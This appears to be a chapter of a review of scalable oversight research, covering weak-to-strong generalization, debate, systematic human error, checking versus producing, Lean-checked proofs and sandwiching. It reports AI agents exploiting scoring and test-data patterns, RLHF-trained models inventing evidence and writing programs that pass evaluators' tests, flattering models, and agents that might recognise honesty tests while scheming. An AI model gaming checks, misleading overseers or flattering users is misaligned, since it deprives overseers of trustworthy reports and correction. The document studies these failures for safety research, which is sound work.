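AI agents have made the largest reported improvement in PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a remote server returned the PGR of each attempt. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modelling task that had produced poor results in 2023. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods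 and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The researchers reduced the risk of leakage by choosing data that a model could not solve just by remembering its pretraining text. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were learning from the answer key indirectly, through their scores. Some also exploited patterns in the test data or the scoring system. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them.

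Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code. This fits the original claim well, since the method helped only where the student already had the knowledge.

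When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough, because they asked it only to choose between two replies by giving a single letter, without reasoning first. They tried only one method, so the result is little evidence of whether others would work at that scale.

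Anthropic says it chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. It hopes that methods found this way will also help train models on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. Developers could still train a student on weak labels for such tasks, but without correct answers they could not calculate its PGR or tell whether the student had surpassed its supervisor or learned to imitate it.

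## The objection that people lack knowledge or judgement, not computing power

Weak-to-strong generalization assumes that the strong model has knowledge its overseer lacks, while most of the theory of debate assumes that the model can do computations its overseer can't. Debate and recursive reward modelling also depend on reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon", as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts it. Two papers from 2026 challenge these assumptions. Lechner and colleagues argue that overseers mainly lack knowledge, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgement is unsound on some of the most important tasks. Irving, a co-author of the second paper, also co-wrote the original debate proposal.

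### Facts that the judge has never learned

No AI is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, but some systems do well on problems that look this hard. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. Lechner and colleagues think such systems probably succeed because they have learned something about the cases that nature produces. Their advantage over people would then consist mostly of learned facts about the world.

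A judge's lack of knowledge is a problem for debate because the PSPACE theorem assumes that every dispute ends in a question the judge can settle. Debaters can break a long computation into steps small enough to check, but they can't do the same with a pattern that a model has learned from a huge number of examples. If the debaters disagree about whether that pattern holds, the judge has nothing to compare it with, and further argument doesn't supply the missing fact.

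Barnes (2021) had already raised a similar worry in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Debate and recursive reward modelling can train a model on questions where people recognise a good explanation of a good answer, but Barnes thought this unlikely to cover everything a model learns from its data. The post proposes giving that knowledge to the overseer. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". Barnes would instead search for written instructions that both fit the labels and seem plausible to people, such as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and have people use them to label new photographs. The main difficulty is that some knowledge may take too long to write down. The method also relies on people to judge which instructions are plausible.

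The argument from complexity theory doesn't fully support Lechner and colleagues' conclusion. Worst-case limits apply to people as well as machines, but a machine can still gain a large advantage by carrying out ordinary steps much faster. Nobody could read the whole Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, however much mathematics they knew. AI systems probably have both kinds of advantage, and the debate theorems deal mainly with the computational one.

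### Debate as a learning problem

Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier theory analyses the debate game but not the training. They model the training as *online learning*, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and adjusts after each:

1. A question arrives, and the first debater, the Proposer, predicts "yes" or "no".
2. The Proposer and the second debater, the Responder, take turns making arguments.
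3. The judge gives a verdict, which both debaters see.
4. If the prediction differs from the correct answer, it counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

The correct answer is the one a Proposer who knew the judge perfectly could defend against any reply. The debaters start with only a list of the ways the judge might rule. The theorems are about the number of mistakes, not computing time, so a faster computer doesn't help the debaters.

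In this model the debaters lack knowledge and get it from the judge, which is nearly the reverse of an AI that knows facts the judge doesn't. The theorems therefore show what can go wrong when an AI learns from verdicts, but they are not evidence that an AI's advantage consists of knowing facts.

One of the paper's examples shows why cooperation between the debaters can help. It has one special question and an endless supply of routine ones. The answer to every routine question is "no", and the debaters know this. But if the Responder argues for "yes", the judge agrees unless the Proposer has picked the right one of two arguments, and the right one varies unpredictably from question to question. The judge always answers the special question correctly, whatever the debaters argue.

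Cooperating debaters answer "no" to the routine questions and ignore the judge's verdicts on them. They make at most one mistake on the special question, because the first verdict reveals its answer. An opposed Proposer tries to minimise its worst-case losses. The worst case is a long run of routine questions, half of which it will lose, so it can guess at random on the special question every time without making the worst case any worse. If the special question comes up in every round, the Proposer is wrong half the time for as long as training lasts.

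The example proves only that opposed debaters can fail. A Proposer that repeated the judge's last verdict on the special question would do equally well in the worst case and would make at most one mistake. The usual standard of good play allows this strategy as well as the one in the example.

A better scoring rule removes some of these failures. If a Responder is scored only on its total losses in the worst case, all strategies are equally good, because the Proposer might be right every time. Agreeing with everything is then as good as any other strategy, and in one example it gives a wrong answer a 1 in 4 chance of persisting forever. If only avoidable losses count, the expected number of mistakes in that example is at most 1.5, however long the debates go on.

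In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation by asking two AI models to look for the source of their disagreement and allowing each to adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. In a standard debate neither side can concede, so a weak judge must always choose between two answers and may do little better than guess. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow instructions, and they say a dishonest model would be a problem for either method. Cooperation also removes the incentive for each model to expose the other's lies.

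### The cost of wrong verdicts

Lechner and colleagues use *d* for the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed if they make no random choices and the judge never errs. They then ask what happens if the judge gives a wrong verdict in *k* rounds.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. If the correct answer is "no", the judge says "no" to every argument. If it is "yes", exactly one argument persuades the judge, and the debaters don't know which. When d is 5, there are 20 arguments, and the two debaters can try them all in ten rounds. They alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" during those rounds, so they make five mistakes, and then they know the answer.

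Now suppose the judge wrongly says "no" the first ten times anyone makes the persuasive argument. To be sure the answer is "no", the debaters have to try each of the 20 arguments eleven times, which takes 110 rounds. Until they find the persuasive argument or rule it out, either answer could be correct. The proof shows that every strategy makes at least about d × k mistakes on average, which is 50 here.

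In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label for each question, and k of the labels may be wrong. The number of mistakes grows as k + √(kL) + L, where L plays the same role as d. The table sets d and L to 5 and leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the totals grow, not their actual values.

| Wrong verdicts or labels (k) | Ordinary online learning | Learning from debate |
|---|---|---|
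| 10 | 22 | 50 |
| 100 | 127 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,076 | 5,000 |

In the long run, each wrong label leads to about one mistake by an ordinary learner, while each wrong verdict in this debate leads to about five. This is because most of the verdicts give the debaters very little information. A "no" may mean that the answer is "no" or only that nobody has found the right argument yet. The debaters learn from the few verdicts that could have been "yes", and those are the ones the judge gets wrong.

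The damage can't be much worse than this, because Lechner and colleagues describe a strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average when k verdicts are wrong. It runs 4k separate learners and takes their majority prediction. Each verdict goes to only one learner, so k wrong verdicts can affect at most a quarter of them.

The d × k result applies to problems that the researchers built to be difficult, with errors in the most harmful places. Nobody has measured d for a real judge, so it isn't clear how close real training would come to this result. Less carefully placed errors can also do serious damage. In another example, every question has the same answer, and the judge rules correctly on three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Debaters who argue at random and predict whatever most past verdicts said will make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue.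 If the judge also rules wrongly in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, the share of correct verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then contain no information about the answer, so the debaters get half of all questions wrong however long they train.

These results fit occasional lapses better than fixed biases. A judge with a fixed bias keeps making errors, so k grows as long as training continues. One could instead treat the biased judge as one of the judges on the debaters' list. The debaters would then learn to give the answers this judge accepts, and those answers would count as correct in the model.

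### Where human judgement is systematically wrong

Bowkis and colleagues focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, the fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research. At each stage, the current agent and human researchers estimate the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the next agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the current agent isn't sabotaging the research.

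One reason is that researchers can't safely test whether the agent would do serious harm, so they have to choose proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or experiments on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then decide how much evidence each result provides about the new agent. An agent that passes an honesty test may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. When research agents start to design their own measures, any flaw in a measure will affect all the later work that relies on it.

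Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts can be wrong together, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds. Repeated testing often corrects such errors in science, but developers might discover an error about a scheming agent only after they had deployed the agent. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how common shared errors are in AI research, so their argument is better as a reason to doubt expert judgement than as an estimate of how often it fails.

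The other main example is combining correlated evidence. Suppose an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and it passes ten tests, each reported in a different paper. A scheming agent would have a 50% chance of passing each test, and an honest one would always pass. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

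Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. A scheming agent's chance of passing any one test rises only from 50% to 55%. But the probability that an agent is scheming after it passes all ten tests rises about 90-fold, to about 9%. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would leave that probability at about 9%.

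Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are not. The research agents may share training data and weights, and the human reviewers may share biases. Researchers could rely on a few key papers to keep the connections simple, but they would then have to trust whoever chose the papers.

Splitting the assessment into parts doesn't remove these problems. One part might be to judge how relevant a single experiment is to the new agent, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. If the judge gets it wrong, every assessment that relies on the experiment is in doubt. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification all assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part.

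### Stable arguments

One reply is that a good argument shouldn't depend on exact judgements. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and Li and colleagues both say that people should distrust an argument that relies on many imprecise judgements and would fail if a few of them changed, so their protocols accept only stable arguments.

This also partly answers the problem of correlated evidence. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority decides it, stability limits the risk of a wrong verdict to about four times the risk for each paper. If each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most about a 20% chance, even if the errors all occur together. Nobody has to work out how the papers are connected. But adding more papers can't make anyone much more certain, because the protocol doesn't assume that they are independent.

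The limit gets weaker when an argument has several levels, because the risk can grow fourfold at each level, or 64-fold over three. To keep the risk of a wrong final verdict below 10%, people would have to misjudge fewer than one in 640 of the smallest claims.

Stability protects much less against a systematic error. If people wrongly accept a method that 17 of the 66 papers use, only 49 sound papers support the claim, so it no longer has a majority. Neither debater can show this to the judge, because in the theorems, people's verdicts define which of the smallest claims are true.

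UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests a way to allow for such errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions within that fraction and replace people's verdicts on them with his own. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds for every set Bob could choose.

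Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. A commenter on the post also asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with people's verdicts. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stopped making progress and then lower it a little, but this would set ε by usefulness rather than safety. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also lets the human make mistakes, but its guarantees depend on a limit on how often they happen, which the method's user has to supply.

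### Parts that are easier than the whole

Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. Even when it is true, the result depends on how the parts combine. Suppose people judge a whole task correctly 70% of the time, and each of its five parts correctly 90% of the time.

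| How the parts decide the answer | Independent errors | Errors always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| All five verdicts must be right | 59% | 90% |
| Three of the five must be right | 99% | 90% |

Splitting the task improves on 70% in three of the four cases, but does worse when every verdict matters and the errors are independent.

The table assumes that no part is especially hard. If people usually misjudge the relevance of a model organism, splitting the assessment will isolate that question but not answer it. It may still help by showing experts where to spend their time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some reason to hope that people can correct their errors through argument. But in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier oversight experiments and found that people had probably done well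 partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. People will lose that advantage as models improve.

### Training on tasks that people judge well

Developers could also avoid the flawed verdicts by training a model only on tasks that people judge well and relying on it to generalize to harder ones. Systematic errors in judging hard tasks would then never enter the training signal, which neither stability nor splitting a task can guarantee. This could also help with an expertise gap, since the overseer doesn't need to know what the model knows about the harder tasks.

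Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn whatever they do measure. Success on other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, isn't strong evidence that the approach works, because people can usually recognise good writing and so can train models on it directly. The model might also learn to imitate human answers, a risk Barnes pointed out before Burns and colleagues did.

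As with weak labels, developers would need correct answers to the hard tasks to tell whether the training had worked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, because the results are already known. This would show whether good judgement carries over to questions that once seemed open. But researchers eventually settled those questions, and they may have no safe way to find out whether an agent is scheming.

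## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

Debate and recursive reward modelling, unlike training only on tasks that people judge well, involve checking a model's results on hard tasks during training. Both methods assume that checking takes less ability than doing the work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike treats this as a general principle. For example, someone buying a smartphone can work out which one they prefer but couldn't build one. He accepts exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including research on AI safety.

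John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, believes people are bad at checking most of what they buy or delegate. He argued about this online with Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Part of their disagreement comes from the phrase "checking is easier", which can mean several things.

### A program that halts

Wentworth objects to citing the belief that P and NP differ as evidence that checking a result is easier than producing it. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier within that group. It doesn't establish how many useful tasks belong to the group.

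Checking a result can be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops), but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Christiano replied that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Someone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, an overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

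Wentworth answered that someone may choose what to submit in order to fool the checker. The checker then has to be right about everything they might submit, including work that only looks clear. Wentworth thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

Christiano thinks a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough. Suppose an AI that submits a flawed result gains one point if the overseer misses the flaw and loses ten if the overseer finds it. Submitting flawed work then loses points on average, even if the overseer finds only one flaw in ten. But the penalty won't deter an AI that can predict which flaws the overseer will find, because it can submit only work with flaws the overseer will miss.

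Christiano also argued that overseers can have help finding flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, because an attacker needs only one, so the defender has to examine everything. But once someone finds a hole, other people can usually confirm it. He had looked at entries to a contest for harmful C programs that seem innocent, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm.

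Wentworth doubted that anyone would notice such examples even if they were common, because it would also be hard to confirm that they were examples. Christiano suggested looking for them in cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who finds a security hole can show that it exists by breaking into the system, even if nobody follows their explanation of it.

That test works well for software, but only when someone can locate and demonstrate the flaw. In the obfuscated arguments from OpenAI's physics debates, the honest debaters knew that something was wrong but couldn't say where. Confirming individual flaws also never establishes that none remain, which is what an overseer usually wants to know before using the program.

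### Who chooses the form of the proof

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI safety, raised a different objection to the halting example. A yes-or-no problem can have many *proof systems*, which are rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. She argued that checking can be harder than producing under one fixed proof system, but never has to be harder if the checker may choose any valid system.

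Checking a result need not be harder than producing it, because a checker given an empty proof can run any algorithm that finds a proof whenever one exists. At worst, the checker does all the work again. The more substantial claim, which most researchers believe, is that some problems in NP take far less work to check than to solve.

How hard an answer is to check can depend on its form. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but an overseer who receives only the product may be unable to confirm in any practical amount of time that it has exactly two prime factors. If the overseer also asks for the two primes, the check takes one multiplication and two fast primality tests. Overseers can often ask for similar help, such as a program together with the reason it halts.

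Redoing the work to check a result is a less useful fallback in oversight. If only the AI being supervised can do the work, a second run may repeat the mistakes of the first.

### Choosing a refrigerator

All of this assumes that the problem has a precise statement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) and the discussion below it, Wentworth gives examples of problems without one, such as choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values. He can't write a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. He couldn't use a mathematical proof either, because it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

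Another participant replied that complexity theory is the wrong tool here. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is also hard to check, but it can be done slowly by trying every possibility, whereas nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the refrigerator. If the buyer had a scoring formula that reflected their values, they could score every model in the shop and take the best. The hard part is getting that scoring formula, and more computing power doesn't provide it.

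Wentworth also thinks that if he researched the things in his house, most would turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed. His example is a desk and screen that slowly make his neck sore. One reply was that this shows only that checking is hard, and that building a better desk from nothing would be harder still. Both points can be true, but an overseer needs verdicts accurate enough to train on, and checking can fall short of that even when it is easier than producing the result.

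### Four claims about checking

The dispute runs together at least four claims:

- **Certificate:** a right answer has a short proof that the overseer can check.
- **Cost:** checking a typical result takes less work than producing it.
- **Selection:** checking stays reliable when someone, or a training process, has selected the results for passing the check.
- **Confirmation:** when someone points out a flaw, the overseer can tell whether it is real.

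Some of these claims can hold for a task while others fail. Wei mentions a website such as Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though people can quickly see whether it is working. That check takes much less work than writing the site, but there may be no certificate that the site is secure, even if an engineer could confirm any particular security hole.

A reviewer who does well on typical results can still fail when an AI searches for results that pass. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of flawed results, and 10% of all results are flawed. If the reviewer approves every sound result, only about 0.6% of the approved results are flawed. Now suppose an AI can try 100 flawed versions, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Training an AI on the reviewer's approval is a similar search for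 results that pass.

| Claim | Debate | Recursive reward modelling | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Only if the debaters must write out the whole argument | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cost | Not needed for the whole task, since the judge rules on one small question | Needed at every level | Not needed |
| Selection | Needed for the small questions where debates end | Needed for the user's verdicts with help | Needed if the student then scores another AI |
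| Confirmation | Needed | Needed for the helpers' objections | Not needed |

Assumption 2 of recursive reward modelling is closest to the claim that checking a result takes less effort than producing it. But the method also needs checks to stay reliable on results selected to pass them, because agents learn from the user's verdicts. In the debate example, the judge's one mistaken belief about whether 15 is prime was enough for a false count to win, since strong players steer toward questions the judge gets wrong. Weak-to-strong generalization requires the least accurate checking, as its supervisor may be wrong quite often. But if developers use the trained student as a reward model, training will push the next agent toward whatever the student wrongly approves.

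Debate and recursive reward modelling also need the opponent or helper to find the flaw and put it into words, which isn't on the list. The confirmation claim applies only once someone has pointed out the flaw.

### Flaws that models detect but do not name

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models both to write summaries and to check them, by predicting whether a summary had a flaw and by describing a flaw in words. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries about over 2,000 short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Each summary covered one topic, such as a story's setting.

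In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, which a reader can confirm from the passage.

People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had the model's critiques, and most of the flaws they reported with this help came directly from the model. Some of the summaries were written by people who had deliberately inserted a misleading error, and readers with critiques found that error 50% more often. This supports the confirmation claim for short texts, where the reader has the source at hand. But as with OpenAI's later bug finder, finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make people's overall verdicts much more accurate.

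Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities in the same models: producing good answers, detecting that an answer has a flaw, and naming the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But they found no clear trend of the gap between detecting flaws and naming them shrinking as models got larger. They concluded that even large models probably have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques.

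If a model detects a flaw but doesn't name it, the overseer has to trust the model or search for the flaw alone, so the confirmation claim doesn't help. Weak-to-strong generalization can make more use of what the model knows, because it tries to elicit the model's own verdict and doesn't need an explanation.

The 2022 models were far weaker than current ones, and a case from November 2026 suggests that AI has become much better at naming flaws. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models.

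To measure such help more carefully, Leike recommends a randomised trial. Researchers insert a subtle flaw into a copy of a real answer, then show each evaluator only one of the two versions, with or without an assistant. Because the researchers know which version has the inserted flaw, they don't need an expert who could have judged the original. The inserted flaws must resemble natural ones, though. Leike acknowledges that flaws inserted by people can be too easy to find, and an assistant might detect the tampering instead of the mistake.

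### Results selected for human approval

Tests of the selection claim have been less favourable, although the best-known experiment has serious faults. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on signals meant to stand in for human approval. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

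The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and one trained on judgements of this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people approved, before and after |
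|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | A rise of 18.3 points |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. When answering questions, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. The evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts. This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion of sending back unclear work, because the overseer has to notice that something is unclear.

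Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that it had cut most of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of the examples, the model saw too little to determine the right answer. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. The code also truncated around a third of the programming problems.

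Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. Even so, their results make the 2024 figures a poor estimate of what ordinary training does.

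In the faulty setup, the reward model couldn't see the passage, like an overseer who lacks the facts, so training favoured persuasive answers whether or not they were correct. But the answering model lacked the facts too, and couldn't have learned to answer correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that knows the answer would learn to mislead an overseer who doesn't.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising for those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model extremely flattering. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning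 from Human Feedback* (2025), a user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied that this was incredibly powerful.

People noticed that failure quickly because flattery on this scale is obvious, though perhaps not to the person being flattered. A false step in a long technical argument would be much harder to notice. More time may help raters find such a step, but it probably does little to correct the flawed judgement of a rater who wants to be agreed with.

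### Proofs checked in Lean

The clearest real case of a wide verification gap comes from the mathematics that AI systems produced in autumn 2026. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Alpöge spent months working with Claude on the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 threads, and another took about 28 minutes using 80. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take a person more than eight years to read at 20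 pages a day.

These checks also withstand selection unusually well. An AI that looks for any file the checker will accept might find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent try to exploit one in Lean unless someone asked it to. He built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result one day after its release. Volunteers had run several checkers on an exported copy so that harmful code in the original files couldn't interfere.

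People still had to confirm that the proved theorem was the intended one. This was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis because its statement is one short definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition.

In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how translating a theorem into Lean can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That statement is only two lines of code, so an expert would notice the mistake. But the formal statement of another theorem, the classification of finite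 simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones.

A correct formal proof may also prove the wrong statement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume it did.

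A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond, so the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof.

A new proof can take longer to check by hand than to produce. Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. A careful reader could easily need longer to check one. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

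### Why most tasks have no such checker

Lean can check a proof because the file contains everything relevant to the proof's correctness, apart from the meaning of the statement. Each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can apply those rules whatever the theorem is for. Wentworth's other examples lack one or more of these features.

| Task | What prevents a complete check |
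|---|---|
| Deciding whether a biology paper's main result is right | The paper doesn't contain enough information |
| Finding out whether one worker caused the failure of a product that 100 people built | Isolating the faulty part would be a large project in itself |
| Checking C code from a contractor | Stating exactly what the code should do may take as much work as writing it |
| Choosing a refrigerator | The buyer can't state the standard |

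With more money, a laboratory could repeat the biology experiment, and engineers could take the failed product apart. A formal check of the C code would still depend on assumptions about the machine and the attacker, which Wentworth expects a security expert to distrust.

Good checkers also take a long time to build. One participant in a related discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to recognise a good encryption method. The time a single check takes doesn't include that earlier work. Mathematicians could check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis quickly because others have already agreed on the definitions and built the library.

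Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI that isn't scheming. Researchers could write one in Lean and perhaps prove that a model satisfies it, but they would still need an informal argument that the definition captures what they are worried about. If people are too easily persuaded by such arguments, the proof would not stop them from accepting a bad definition.

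## Can a judge without the expertise reach the right verdict?

Most tasks have no checker like Lean, so an overseer who lacks the expertise has to rely on what AI systems tell them, which may be wrong or deliberately misleading. To test whether this can work, researchers use questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. The results depend heavily on what the judge lacks.

### Sandwiching

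*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching evaluations, which measure judges against experts. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements, using the model and any other helpful tools.

One example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, contained more information about symptoms and remedies than most people know, but it tended to answer like a random internet user. People with no medical training would try to get it to give the best advice it could. Doctors could grade the results at the end but not help with the training, because the aim is a method that still works when no human has more expertise than the model.

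A commenter on the sandwiching proposal compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. Only the owner knows what the contract should achieve, and only the lawyer knows the law. The goal is for them to write as good a contract together as an owner who was also a lawyer would write alone. People have faced this problem for centuries, and the commenter thought they had no good solution.

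In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. People could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

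| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

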